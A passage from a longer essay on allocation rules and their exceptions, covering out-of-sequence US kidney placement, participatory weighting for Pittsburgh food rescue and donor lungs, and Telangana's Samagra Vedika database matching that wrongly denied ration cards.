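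Organisations also began skipping patients much earlier, with the median list position of the first bypass code falling from 466 to 29. (The figures quoted in news coverage, 393 and 28, cover only donors whose other kidney went to a patient in sequence.) Each position is a patient, and one centre can have many patients on a list. The median number of centres that received offers before the first skip fell much less, from between 12 and 14 to 9 or 10. Most of the drop in list position came between 2020 and 2021, when the new circles took effect. The circles probably caused part of the drop by mixing patients from more centres near the top of each list.

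The registry depends on procurement staff to describe their own departures from the rule. *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation leads to underrecognition* examined the reasons staff typed. In 122 transplants in 2021 and 430 in 2023, staff chose an "other" code but typed an explanation that clearly described skipping patients. Such cases made up 12% of out-of-sequence transplants in 2023, and five organisations were responsible for two-thirds of them. Yu and colleagues included these cases by searching the typed text for words like "expedited" and "aggressive". They may still have missed some, because certain open offers require centres to enter ordinary refusals for the patients who were skipped.

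### Who received the kidneys

For 4,313 donors, one kidney went to a patient in sequence and the other to a patient out of sequence. Yu and colleagues compared the two recipients of each donor's kidneys. Since both kidneys came from the same donor, the donor's age or illnesses cannot explain the differences between the recipients.

| | Kidney placed in sequence | Kidney placed out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
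| Recipient's median list position | 9 | 462 |
| Median time in cold storage | 19.4 hours | 24.1 hours |
| Transplanted before needing dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Median time on dialysis, for the others | 4.7 years | 2.7 years |
| Private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Women | 43.1% | 33.9% |
| Black recipients | 40.3% | 32.4% |

Out-of-sequence recipients were also older and more often had a college degree. Patient and kidney survival did not differ significantly between the two groups.

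A weakness of the comparison is that it omits the patients who were next in line for the second kidney. A patient in ninth place has usually got there by waiting a long time. The patient in 50th place has probably waited less, so some of the gap in dialysis time would exist even if organisations never skipped anyone. The figures show that patients who receive kidneys out of sequence are more advantaged than those at the top of the list, but not how much more advantaged they are than the patients they displaced.

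Local practice may matter too. *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation* (Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues, 2026) compared 89 recipients of out-of-sequence kidneys with 409 others at the University of Wisconsin. The 89 were older, had waited about 400 days less and were more likely to have avoided dialysis. The groups did not differ by sex or race, though a sample of 89 could easily miss a moderate difference. Parajuli and colleagues suggest that their centre chose patients who could tolerate the risk of such a kidney, which would be a medical reason for favouring older people with fewer immune complications. They could not determine why the kidneys had been allocated out of sequence, because nobody had recorded the reasons in a standard form.

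A patient's chances also depend on where she is registered. *Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities* found that a limited number of centres performed a third of out-of-sequence transplants. A patient can do little if her centre doesn't have the kind of relationship with a procurement organisation that leads to these transplants, and she may not know that it matters.

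### Whether skipping saves kidneys

The best defence of skipping patients is that following the list strictly wastes organs. According to *The Reality of Kidney Nonuse* (2025), by the procurement organisations' trade body, AOPO, American surgeons recovered 9,266 kidneys in 2024 that were not transplanted, 83% more than five years earlier. Ashlagi and Roth argue that working through the list slowly is unfair as well as inefficient, because every usable kidney that is wasted lengthens the wait for future patients. They do not defend the current practice, in which organisations differ on when to skip, patients cannot see how they decide, and open offers let centres favour particular patients.

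There is some evidence that organ procurement organisations depart from the computed order for kidneys that are more likely to go unused. Guan, Studnia and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Predictions for Assessing Hard-to-Place Deceased Donor Kidneys*, trained models on donors from January 2022 to June 2023 to predict whether all of a donor's recovered kidneys would go unused, then tested them on donors from the following six months. Using information available when the kidneys went into cold storage, the best model predicted an average risk of 22% for donors whose kidneys were placed in sequence, 40% for those with at least one kidney placed out of sequence, and 72% for those whose kidneys went unused.

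The 40% understates the risk of out-of-sequence kidneys going unused under strict sequence, so it would be unfair to the organisations to conclude from it that most would have found a recipient anyway. The model was trained on data from a period when the organisations were already skipping patients, so a kidney counted as used even if it was used only because patients were skipped. The model can't be used to estimate how much higher the risk would have been under strict sequence.

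The kidney pairs suggest the opposite. When an organisation skipped patients to place a donor's second kidney, a centre had already accepted the first through the list, usually for a patient near the top. If the worry was that few centres would want this donor's kidneys, the centre that had just accepted one was the obvious place to send the other. Yet 86% of these second kidneys went to a different centre, and they typically travelled further than those that went to the same one. Yu and colleagues suggest that a centre may not want to take the same risk twice. Another possible reason is that one kidney was damaged or had unusual anatomy, which the national data do not record.

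When organisations began skipping patients before position 100, the earlier refusals were more often about the patient (too ill for surgery, for example) and less often about the donor or the organ. Refusals about the patient do not suggest that the kidney is bad. Ashlagi and Roth report that about 28% of kidneys go unused, but only 12% do after a centre has declined for a single patient before recovery. Surgeons probably consider the particular patient only once they have decided that the kidney is good enough for somebody. When a centre declines for several patients at once, the share that go unused rises to 35%, and after five centres have done so it reaches 88%.

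National trends haven't settled whether skipping patients in the computed order prevents kidneys from going unused. Non-use rose along with skipping, and OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* cites this as evidence against the claim. But procurement organisations were also recovering more kidneys of marginal quality, so non-use might have risen even faster without skipping.

More recently, skipping has declined, and waste has not increased. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) compares the year before the end of October 2024 with the year after. The out-of-sequence share of transplants fell from 20.2% to 16.8%, while the share of recovered kidneys that surgeons transplanted rose from 69.7% to 72.0%. The OPTN, on whose board Reed sits, had revised the quality index at the start of the second year, and federal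 pressure on the organisations was growing, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause of either change. The fall in skipping came among the better kidneys. In the worst category, with an index above 85%, the out-of-sequence share stayed at about 30%. This is roughly what one would expect if the organisations had given up the skips that were hardest to justify.

Livers and lungs are also placed out of sequence. The share of livers placed this way rose from 5% in 2019 to 18% in 2024, and *Evolution of out-of-sequence liver allocation, 2019-2024* (Henson, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found no correlation between an organisation's use of the practice and its yield from donors. *Allocation Out of Sequence in Lung Transplant* (Halpern, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that lungs placed out of sequence were more medically complex and went to less acutely ill recipients.

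Skipping patients probably prevents some kidneys from going unused, but nobody knows how many. The data do not show whether an organisation tried skipping patients for a kidney that went unused, so researchers can see when skipping led to a transplant but not when it failed to.

### Conflicting federal instructions

The federal government had given procurement organisations reasons to skip patients on the list. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which runs public health insurance, judges them partly on how many of the organs they recover are transplanted. When it was drafting those standards, commenters objected that organisations sometimes run out of time because they have to follow the list. The agency replied that the constraints of the allocation system did not justify failing to place a usable organ. It pointed to a regulation that lets transplant programmes give an organ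 that would otherwise be wasted to any suitable patient.

The health department, to which the agency belongs, later advised the OPTN that this regulation gives the power to transplant centres and does not authorise procurement organisations to skip anyone. An organisation might therefore be unable to meet its targets without leaving the list and breaking the allocation rules. Joel Adler, a surgeon who worked on the paired-kidney study, said in an interview that workarounds are almost inevitable when outside pressures don't match shared goals (Yu, 2026, *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*).

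On 21 February 2025 the department directed the OPTN to bring the practice under control. It wanted an audit of the "other" code, clearer refusal codes, a definition of what counts as an offer, a ban on "batched" offers and a public tool showing how often patients lose their place. The OPTN replied with a plan on 31 March, but its operations committee warned that these tasks would not solve the whole problem. The committee thought that the allocation system could not cope with the growing complexity of donors, and that skipping patients was an attempt to compensate. It also proposed writing criteria for permitted departures, perhaps based on list position or hours in cold storage. It expected the new offer rules and these criteria to take 19 to 36 months.

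The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which oversees the OPTN, answered in July that transplantation was the goal, but that allocation should be fair and comply with the law (HRSA, 2025). In a letter the same month, HRSA also raised concerns about how a proposed policy for placing kidneys faster would work.

By January 2026, an OPTN working group had several ideas for the board, including a standard fast route for kidneys that meet set thresholds, with time limits on decisions, according to the meeting summary (OPTN, 2026). On that route, several centres could consider a kidney simultaneously, and it would go to the highest-ranked patient whose centre accepted. The group also wanted every valid offer to be electronic, time-stamped and tied to a particular donor and patient, so that auditors could check it later. These ideas were still concepts and had not yet gone through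 legal review or public comment. In April, the group's chair told the board that implementing the policies would depend heavily on computer systems and timing (OPTN, 2026).

### When an override serves the rule

A coordinator who tries to save a kidney by skipping offers that would probably be refused exercises a moral agency that Marta's caseworker had little room for. She acts on a reason the software did not account for and changes who gets a transplant. But patients and the public have their say mainly through the rule. Patients, donors or their carers sit on the OPTN's committees, and anyone can comment on a proposed policy. When a coordinator departs from the list, that influence no longer affects who gets the kidney. The patient who would have been next may be unable to object, because she and her surgeon may not know she was skipped. Sarah Meredith, in Britain, could find nobody able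 to override her score. In the United States, a coordinator can override a kidney patient's place on the list, but the patient has no way to reach that coordinator.

An override can still serve the rule's purpose. The OPTN ranks patients so that kidneys go to them in a fair order, but a discarded kidney helps no patient. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition can be applied to the coordinator as well as to the software. She should skip patients when the kidney would otherwise be lost, and follow the order when it would not. Current practice meets the first requirement better than the second. In the year to October 2024, 8% of transplanted kidneys in the best category were placed out of sequence, although surgeons used about 97% of all kidneys recovered in that category. Some of those 8% may have had problems that the index does not measure, but it is hard to believe that all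 of them did.

The reason for an override also limits how far it should go. If a kidney will spoil while 40 centres refuse it, the coordinator has a reason to skip patients whose centres would refuse, but not to let the receiving centre pick any patient it likes. If that centre has ten suitable patients who would accept, the national list already ranks them, and following it would take no extra time. An open offer, which lets the centre choose, discards that ranking too, so the rule no longer decides who gets the kidney.

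Transplant centres might answer that they know which of their patients can get to hospital tonight. Ashlagi and Roth suggest that centres prepare a small group of patients in advance who are ready to accept a marginal kidney. Centres could then still use what they know, but they would make the choice before the kidney arrives. Centres also skip patients on their own initiative, by declining a kidney for someone near the top of the list and accepting it for someone lower down. *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions* tests the hypothesis that they do this when they judge that the skipped patient would be better off waiting. A surgeon who makes that judgement at least knows the patient and can be asked to explain it to her, whereas a coordinator at a procurement organisation usually has no such relationship with the people she passes over.

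Even well-judged overrides add up to a policy that no coordinator chose. Suppose that 100 kidneys are at risk of going unused, and that following the list would place 60 while skipping early would place 90. Skipping saves 30 kidneys, but it may also send the other 60 to people who would not have received them in list order, and nobody can tell afterwards which kidneys belonged to which group. A coordinator deciding about one kidney sees only that it might be lost. Whoever sets the rule has to decide whether 30 more transplants justify up to 60 people losing their turn, much as Thoma's planner has to consider 100 rescues together. Because 56 organisations each use their own threshold, the country has in effect adopted an answer that nobody proposed.

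One solution is to write the exceptions into the rule. *Fixing a Mismatch* proposes giving older recipients who live nearby priority for older kidneys, so that some placements now made out of sequence would follow the sequence. Ashlagi and Roth would go further and recalculate the list after each refusal, using what the biopsy and refusals had revealed. Surgeons' judgements would still affect where the kidney went, but through a published procedure that applied to everyone. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that refusals can reflect human biases, so a procedure that relies on them would need to be checked for bias.

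The rule would also need well-chosen thresholds. The proposals that Guan and colleagues discuss would open the fast route to kidneys with an index of 75% or more, yet an earlier trial that used the index to speed up offers did not increase the number of kidneys used. Their own models did better by including refusals, but no model will account for a cancelled flight, so coordinators will still need some freedom to depart from the list. If they had to record their reason at the time and notify the centres they skipped, those centres could challenge a bad decision. The challenge would come too late to change what happened to that kidney, but it could affect how the organisation handled the next one.

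## Donated food and donor lungs: letting those affected set the weights

Doctors and statisticians chose the numbers in the British liver formula, and patients could only comment on them. Two American projects asked a wider group of people for such numbers. In Pittsburgh, researchers built a model of each participant's views on who should get donated food, then had the models vote on where donations should go. The national transplant network asked patients, professionals and members of the public to compare the criteria for allocating donor lungs. Taking part could give people more control over the rule than Marta has over her city's points, but only if someone used their answers.

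### Choosing who gets surplus food

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects food that shops and caterers would otherwise throw away. A donor calls, a dispatcher picks an organisation such as a pantry or shelter, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day, each dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations. Many went to whichever organisation came to mind or reliably answered the phone, and a fifth of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

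The charity wanted software to spread the food more evenly, but its staff were unsure how to balance need against distance. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers' time but favours those who need it less. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues reported putting this choice to 23 participants over a year: the three employees who oversaw matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six people from donor organisations.

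Each participant began by judging 40 to 50 pairs of invented recipients. One might be ten minutes away in a district with 10% poverty, and the other 40 minutes away in a district with 45%. The pairs also differed in such things as the number of clients, household income, access to fresh food and the weeks since the last donation. From the participant's choices, software estimated a weight for each factor, so that

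score of a recipient = weight₁ × factor₁ + weight₂ × factor₂ + …

and the recipient she had chosen usually had the higher score. The method assumes that a person's judgement varies a little each time, so it expects inconsistent answers when two recipients score almost the same.

In a second session, participants wrote their own rule by giving points to each factor. Most then judged another 50 to 100 pairs to update the learned model. The researchers later showed each participant both models as graphs, without saying which was which, and went through cases where the two gave different answers. Of the 15 people who reached this stage, ten felt that the learned model represented them better and five preferred their written rule. On 50 new pairs, the learned models predicted between 56% and 94% of a participant's choices, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

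The way the researchers asked also affected the answers. One employee's written rule favoured poor districts, but her pairwise choices favoured short drives, because the pairs made her think about daily logistics. She liked the rule as an ideal but chose the learned model. A shelter director chose his written rule, although it predicted 76% of his answers and the learned model predicted 90%. He thought policy should come from principles, not from a series of single cases. Tracking requires an allocation to respond to people's reasons, but each of these participants had given two sets of reasons and had to decide which to stand by.

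### A vote on each donation

When a donation comes in, every participant's model ranks all the eligible recipients. The software combines the rankings with a Borda count, a voting method that assigns points by rank. With three options, a voter's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none.

The participants also discussed how much each group's votes should count. All but one thought that it should depend on the group's role. On average they gave the staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Suppose that a donation could go to a nearby pantry, a shelter further out or an after-school club across the city, and that the members of each group agree:

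| Group | Votes | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | pantry | shelter | club |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | club | shelter | pantry |
| Volunteers | 19 | shelter | club | pantry |
| Donors | 11 | club | shelter | pantry |

The shelter gets 46 + 24 + (2 × 19) + 11 = 119 points, the pantry gets 2 × 46 = 92, and the club gets (2 × 24) + 19 + (2 × 11) = 89. The shelter wins even though only the volunteers put it first, because nobody put it last. If only first choices counted, the pantry would win.

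The size of each group's share matters just as much. If each of the 23 participants had one vote, the club would beat the shelter by 34 points to 29. Under the shares the participants chose, each of the three employees has about 15 votes and each of the eight recipient organisations has three.

The dispatcher sees the 12 highest-ranked organisations. For each one, the screen shows its Borda score, its average rank in each group and any factors on which it stands out, such as a very high poverty rate. She then chooses the recipient herself. Almost all the participants wanted a person to make this choice, since a dispatcher may have information about a recipient that the software lacks.

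### Effects on the food and on the participants

Lee and colleagues tested the models on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had placed over five months in 2018. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one organisation gets them all. The index fell from 68 under the dispatchers to 42 under the models. The half of the organisations that received least got about 20% of the donations instead of 5%. The median poverty rate in the recipients' districts rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, while the median trip fell slightly, from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

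These results come from a simulation, in which no dispatcher could ignore a suggestion and no recipient could turn the food down. They also don't isolate the effect of participation, because the study did not test a formula written by staff alone. Choosing an eligible recipient at random gave a Gini index of 32, so software can spread food evenly without input from anybody. The shift towards poorer districts is more likely to be an effect of the votes, since random choice did not produce it, but a staff formula might have produced it too.

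Participants said that including several groups made both the algorithm and the charity seem fairer. Eight came to view the charity more favourably, some because they had found the choices hard themselves. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, though she still called the algorithm fair. The interviewers had built the system with these participants, who had volunteered for the study and were paid $10 an hour, so people outside the project might be less impressed.

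The participants also learned about their own views and one another's. One volunteer noticed that she had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size should not matter. The employees discovered that some of them favoured mid-sized organisations and others large ones. They also found that the volunteers' models varied widely, although they had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives. One employee suspected that she had mostly been hearing from the people who complained. Such findings could improve dispatchers' decisions even if the charity never used the models, because people can better explain and defend criteria they are aware of.

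### What happened to the votes

Lee and colleagues planned to put the system into use next. The tool that 412 Food Rescue later adopted seems to work differently. *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution*, a July 2024 article from Food Rescue Hero, which makes the charity's dispatch software, describes a feature called Suggested Nonprofits. The feature leaves out organisations that are closed or can't take the food, and ranks the others higher if they are close to the donor or have not received food for a while. The article credits earlier research with Lee but mentions no personal models or voting.

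In the study, the staff's models had given the most weight to distance and time since the last donation. The other groups had weighted most factors fairly equally, including poverty, income and access to food. Food Rescue Hero says it left out food insecurity data because the figures don't cover all the places where its partners work. Whatever the reason, the new ranking looks more like the employees' views than those of anyone else who took part.

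It may still be an improvement on the old practice. Ridge reports in *People Over Algorithms* that deliveries have doubled since the feature was launched at the quarter of sites that had received the fewest. But Ridge works for the software's maker, and there is no comparison group. In addition, sites with unusually few deliveries in one period tend to get more in the next, even if nothing else changes.

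One of the WeBuildAI researchers, Alexandros Psomas, later helped to build a food system without voting. *Automating Food Drop* (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024) describes a programme in Indiana that sends rejected truckloads of food to food banks. The software finds the food bank nearest the driver's starting point and the one nearest the destination, then picks whichever has received less food per person served. In simulations for Indiana, drivers travelled 12% further than on their best route, and the food banks' shares per person were almost equal. A food bank can refuse a load, and after five refusals a person takes over.

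This rule is far easier to explain than 23 models and a weighted vote. If everyone involved already agrees that food-insecure people should get equal amounts, there is little reason to ask them for weights. But the belief that they should get equal amounts is a moral view about need, and the Indiana food banks and their clients did not vote on it.

### Comparing the criteria for lungs

The OPTN, the national transplant network, had ranked lung patients since 2005 by a score that combined the danger of waiting with expected survival after a transplant. Both were measured over one year, and the danger of waiting counted twice as much as survival after a transplant. But the score only ranked patients within fixed classes, such as those inside or outside a circle around the donor's hospital. A healthier patient just inside the circle could therefore be offered the lungs before a very ill patient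 just outside it.

The OPTN wanted to replace the classes with one composite score. Patients would get a rating from 0 to 1 on each criterion, and the score would be the sum of these ratings, each multiplied by its weight. The criteria were medical urgency, survival after transplant, being under 18, having been a living donor, how easily the organ could reach the patient, and biological traits, such as blood type or height, that make a suitable donor hard to find.

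To help set the weights, the OPTN ran a public exercise from August to early October 2020. For each pair of criteria, respondents said which should matter more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). A method called the analytic hierarchy process turns these answers into weights. If someone considers urgency three times as important as survival, and survival twice as important as placement, then urgency should be six times as important as placement. The weights are then in the ratio 6 : 2 : 1, or about 67%, 22% and 11%. Real answers are rarely this consistent, so the method calculates the weights that fit them most closely.

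Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, counted 196 respondents, who spent eight minutes on it on average. Staff of transplant hospitals made up 44% and patients, a category that included relatives, 31%. The OPTN's lung committee had done the exercise too. At a meeting that the OPTN summarised in October 2020, it reviewed both sets of results and prepared to repeat the exercise two days later. Its OPTN update of January 2021 gives the final result:

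| Criterion | Public exercise | Committee before | Committee after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 18% | 27% | 29% |
| Survival after transplant | 19% | 10% | 13% |
| Under 18 | 22% | 26% | 31% |
| Biology | 18% | 19% | 17% |
| Past living donor | 11% | 9% | 4% |
| Ease of placement | 10% | 9% | 6% |

(Alcorn's table prints 10% for the committee's first weight on biology, but the column then falls short of 100%. His figure of 54% for the committee's three equity criteria implies 19%.)

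After seeing the public results, the committee moved closer to them on survival after transplant but further away on urgency, children, past donors and placement. The gaps across the six criteria totalled 26 percentage points before the meeting and 38 after. The committee also had to consider the law and written comments, so the larger gap does not prove that it ignored the respondents. But its two main priorities, urgency and childhood, had hardly changed since February 2020, when they also came first in a working group's trial run, according to the OPTN's summary.

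The committee then requested computer simulations of four sets of weights. One set was nearly identical to the committee's own, and another gave urgency and survival 21% each. The equal weighting may partly reflect the public's views, because every group of respondents had wanted survival to count for more, relative to urgency, than it did under the old score. When comparing only those two factors, the general public gave urgency 36% and survival 64%, nearly reversing the old balance. The new system took effect on 9 March 2023, according to the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance (2024).

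### Who was invited

The pantry clients who eat the donated food did not take part in WeBuildAI. Lee and colleagues explain that clients usually don't know how donations reach a pantry and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. But clients could be reached in person. Two years earlier, for *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*, Lee, Kim and Lizarondo had interviewed five of them while they waited their turn at a pantry. Those interviews helped determine which factors the models would include, but clients had no influence on the weights.

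Anyone could do the lung exercise, but most respondents in the patient group had already had a transplant or were related to someone who had. Patients still on the waiting list, who had the most to gain or lose, were a minority of the group. The OPTN's method of averaging also affected how much influence each group had. The public column in the table gives six groups equal weight. Hospital staff and patients made up 75% of respondents but were only two of the six groups, so the remaining quarter of respondents had two-thirds of the influence and patients had one-sixth. The simple average would have given patients more influence, but it would have favoured hospital staff most.

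Taking part in *WeBuildAI* also required time that not everyone had. Eight people dropped out after the first session or two, mostly because their schedules or jobs changed. All but one of the participants were white, and 14 of the 16 who gave their education had a degree. *Heterogeneous participation and allocation skews* (2025) argues that participation in allocation systems follows existing privilege, and asks whether the information a system gains from people's choices justifies this inequality. Ridge gives the example of a bulletin board where donors post food for charities to claim, and says the charities with staff to spare would get most of it. Voting on weights is less risky, since a pantry that misses the vote can still receive food, but the rule may reflect the needs of those who had time to vote.

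### Whether the answers bound anyone

Lee and colleagues distinguish direct participation, in which people's input goes straight into the algorithm, from mediated participation, in which it informs designers who then decide. Their voting models were direct, because if a recipient organisation's model changed its ranking, the points changed without any official intervening. The lung exercise was mediated from the start. Alcorn reminded the committee that the results were "not a public opinion survey", and the committee was free to choose other weights.

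The participants in Pittsburgh had more formal power, but their votes may never have changed where any food went, because the charity could decide whether to use the system at all. The lung respondents only gave advice, but they gave it to a committee that was about to rewrite a national rule. Their answers might have had more effect on patients, although nobody can say how much without knowing what the committee would have done otherwise.

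How much a person can affect an outcome therefore depends on the institution as well as the voting method. If a city asked Marta's neighbours to set the points for rent grants, they would have little control if the council could quietly drop the result the following year. The city could commit to using their points for a fixed period, or to giving public reasons for any change.

### What participants could foresee

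People find it hard to control a rule whose effects they can't predict. Lee and colleagues come close to admitting this when they discuss cheating. They argue that a participant could hardly gain by giving false answers, because her model, alongside everyone else's, will help to decide many future donations that she can't foresee. For the same reason, an honest participant will find it hard to know what she is voting for.

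Lung respondents had a further difficulty, because they weighed the criteria while the committee was still working on the rating scales. Suppose that Nadia and Owen need the same lung and differ only in urgency and ease of placement. With the committee's final weights of 29 for urgency and 6 for placement:

| | Urgency rating | Placement rating | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 0.50 | 0.20 | 14.5 + 1.2 = 15.7 |
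| Owen | 0.30 | 1.00 | 8.7 + 6.0 = 14.7 |

Nadia gets the lung. But if the experts who design the urgency scale make it half as steep, her rating becomes 0.25 and Owen's 0.15. With the weights unchanged, she then has 8.45 points and he has 10.35, so the lung goes to Owen.

The OPTN's own analysis had this problem. Researchers estimated that the old policy implicitly gave distance a weight of 81%. The figure was so high because they had compared a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. Over more realistic distances, its weight was much lower, though still the largest. UNOS, whose staff ran the exercise for the OPTN, hoped the method would help separate clinical decisions from ethical ones. That is hard because the technical choice of units can undo an ethical decision about how much each factor should count.

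Simulations can show such effects before a rule comes into force. In a later conference abstract, Alcorn reported that early modelling predicted deaths on the waiting list would fall by more than a third. The committee could use simulations to choose among sets of weights, but the respondents had already given their answers by then.

### How the design of a ranking creates gaps

Scarcity can also change the effects of a rule whose weights stay the same. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare two designs. Under strict ranking, an agency serves everyone in the top category before anyone in the next, and people in the category where supplies run out have an equal chance of being served. Under what they call weighted prioritisation, each category gets a fixed share of the supply. They assume the agency treats everyone within a category alike,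 so any gap between social groups comes from the design and from how the groups are spread across categories.

Suppose that 100 people apply for a grant from the East side of a city and 100 from the West. The top category contains 90 applicants from the East and 10 from the West, and the lower category contains the rest. Under the second design, the top category gets 70% of the grants. The table shows the share of each side's applicants who can expect one:

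| Grants | Strict ranking: East / West | Ratio | Fixed shares: East / West | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 94% / 46% | 2.0 | 92% / 48% | 1.9 |
| 120 | 92% / 28% | 3.3 | 79% / 41% | 1.9 |
| 100 | 90% / 10% | 9.0 | 66% / 34% | 1.9 |
| 50 | 45% / 5% | 9.0 | 33% / 17% | 1.9 |

With 140 grants, the two designs treat the West almost equally well. With 100 grants, strict ranking makes an applicant from the East nine times as likely to succeed as one from the West, although neither the rule nor the applicants have changed. Moon and Guha show that this ratio can grow without limit as resources become scarcer. In the example, that would happen if the West had nobody in the top category. The choice of measure also matters, because cutting the grants from 100 to 50 halves the gap from 80 to 40 percentage points but leaves the ratio at nine.

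A large gap can be fair if the top category contains the people in greatest need, because strict ranking serves them first and more of them live in the East. With 100 grants, fixed shares would turn away 30 people from the top category and help 30 from the lower one instead. Moon and Guha's result shows that a council cannot judge a priority rule without considering how much there will be to distribute, but it doesn't settle which rule is better.

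Neither of the American projects put this choice to its participants. Both used weights only to calculate each candidate's place in a strict ranking. A donor lung goes to the highest-ranked patient who can accept it, and no share of lungs is set aside for those lower down. In the food rankings, an organisation that has just received a donation usually drops down the list, which gives others a better chance. The six lung criteria contain nothing similar, although a patient who is repeatedly passed over may eventually rise by becoming more ill.

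### Consultation without power

*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) criticises methods that collect people's preferences and combine them into an algorithm, with WeBuildAI among its examples. The objection in its title applies to both projects. Participants in Pittsburgh could say which of two organisations should get a donation, but the researchers had already decided that a central system would match food to organisations. The lung committee had chosen its criteria before the public exercise began, so someone who thought years spent waiting should count could say so in a comment but could not give them any weight.

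A more serious worry is that consultation can win support for decisions the organisers would have made anyway. WeBuildAI's participants came to trust the charity more, yet the ranking the charity later adopted leaves out several factors they cared about. Lee and colleagues note that telling people about their involvement can build trust even when designers keep full control. A less scrupulous agency could exploit this, though there is no sign that anyone in Pittsburgh set out to do so.

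Defenders of such projects can reply that nearly all the participants, including those from recipient organisations, gave the staff the largest share of the votes because the staff knew the whole operation. That is a good reason to give experts more say, but it is a weaker defence of the particular shares, because clients had no part in setting them and might not have given the charity almost half the votes.

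There is also a case for not letting respondents make the final decision. If the OPTN had adopted the general public's balance between urgency and survival, some very ill patients would probably have lost their place to healthier ones. The committee has to follow the law and justify its policy in public, while people who answered in eight minutes would not have had to defend those deaths. Lee and colleagues also warn that an open vote may let in views that no public body should act on, and they suggest limiting the vote to principles that everyone could accept.

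But the committee could keep the final decision and still give respondents more influence. It could let them propose criteria before it fixes the list, and explain in writing why its weights differ from theirs. The committee was able to revise its own answers after seeing new information, and the OPTN could let respondents do the same by showing them the simulated effects of their weights and asking again.

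## Food rations in Telangana: officials and a faulty database match

In the southern Indian state of Telangana, a household that owns a car cannot get a ration card for subsidised food. To find out who owns a car, officials have relied since 2016 on Samagra Vedika, a system that merges government databases into one profile of each resident. Officials could overrule the system, so formally a person still made every decision. But they refused a card to Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad, because the software had wrongly listed her husband as the owner of another man's car.

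### Joining the databases

India promises cheap grain to about two-thirds of its 1.4 billion people. In Telangana, a household qualifies for a food card if it earns less than 150,000 rupees (about $1,800) a year in the countryside or 200,000 in a city, and has no four-wheeled vehicle, no business such as a shop or rice mill, and no member with a regular job. The state issues the card to the oldest woman in the household. Officials used to check eligibility by visiting homes and examining documents, according to Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), the main investigation of the system.

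Posidex Technologies, a private company, built Samagra Vedika in 2016 to profile people of interest for the Hyderabad police. The state tried it on food cards the same year and had extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018. The software searches up to 30 databases for each applicant. If it finds a close enough match to a record that fails one of the eligibility criteria, it marks the applicant as ineligible.

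The databases record the same people inconsistently. In Amnesty International's example, a man might appear as "N Radha Murali Krishna" in one and "N Radha Muralee Krishna" in another. A program that accepted only identical spellings would miss the match, so Samagra Vedika uses entity resolution, a technique for estimating which records belong to the same person.

The software first cleans the records and sorts them into blocks of possible matches, such as people in the same district, so it doesn't have to compare every record with every other. Within each block, it compares records in pairs and scores how similar they are. It accepts the pairs that score above a threshold, then groups the matched records into one cluster per person.

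Take two invented applicants, Abdul Karim and Venkat Rao. The car register lists an Abdul Kareem Khan, who is a neighbour of Karim's, and a Venkata Rao K., who is the applicant Rao himself. Suppose that the name counts for 50% of the score, the address for 30% and the father's name for 20%:

| Applicant | Name | Address | Father's name | Score | Same man? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karim | 80 | 90 | 90 | 40 + 27 + 18 = 85 | no |
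| Rao | 70 | 80 | 95 | 35 + 24 + 19 = 78 | yes |

At a threshold of 75, the software links both applicants to a car, and Karim wrongly loses his rations. At 90, it links neither to a car, and Rao keeps a card he isn't entitled to. At 80, it makes both errors. No threshold gets both men right, because the false match scores higher than the true one. A phone number or date of birth might distinguish the two matches, if both databases recorded it. Clustering can also make an error worse. If the software has already linked Khan's car to Khan's house and salary, it may attribute those to Karim too.

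Real systems usually learn from data how to weigh such clues. Amnesty International infers from a presentation the state gave to the World Bank that Samagra Vedika compares names, addresses, birth dates, phone numbers and fathers' names. The exact design is secret, including the threshold and whether the state or the company chose it.

Whoever chose the threshold set part of the allocation rule. Engineers often choose a threshold by assigning a cost to each kind of error and minimising the total. If they count only the state's budget, wrongly letting a household keep its card costs money and wrongly cancelling a card saves money, so the cheapest threshold is very low. There is no evidence that anyone in Telangana did this calculation. But Amnesty International points out that a government that buys such a system to save money needs it to find enough ineligible people to justify the price.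 In its presentation to the World Bank, the state began with the savings and mentioned false accusations of fraud much later.

### Another man's car

Bismillah Bee's husband, Syed Ali, pulled a rickshaw. She peels garlic for a living and shares three rooms with 12 relatives. Because the family was officially classed as poor, the couple could buy up to 12 kilograms of rice at one rupee a kilogram, compared with about 40 rupees in the market. The authorities cancelled their ration card in 2016, left her renewal application undecided for four years and rejected it in 2021, when Ali was seriously ill with cancer. They said this was because the family had a four-wheeler. Samagra Vedika had wrongly matched Syed Ali to a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali.

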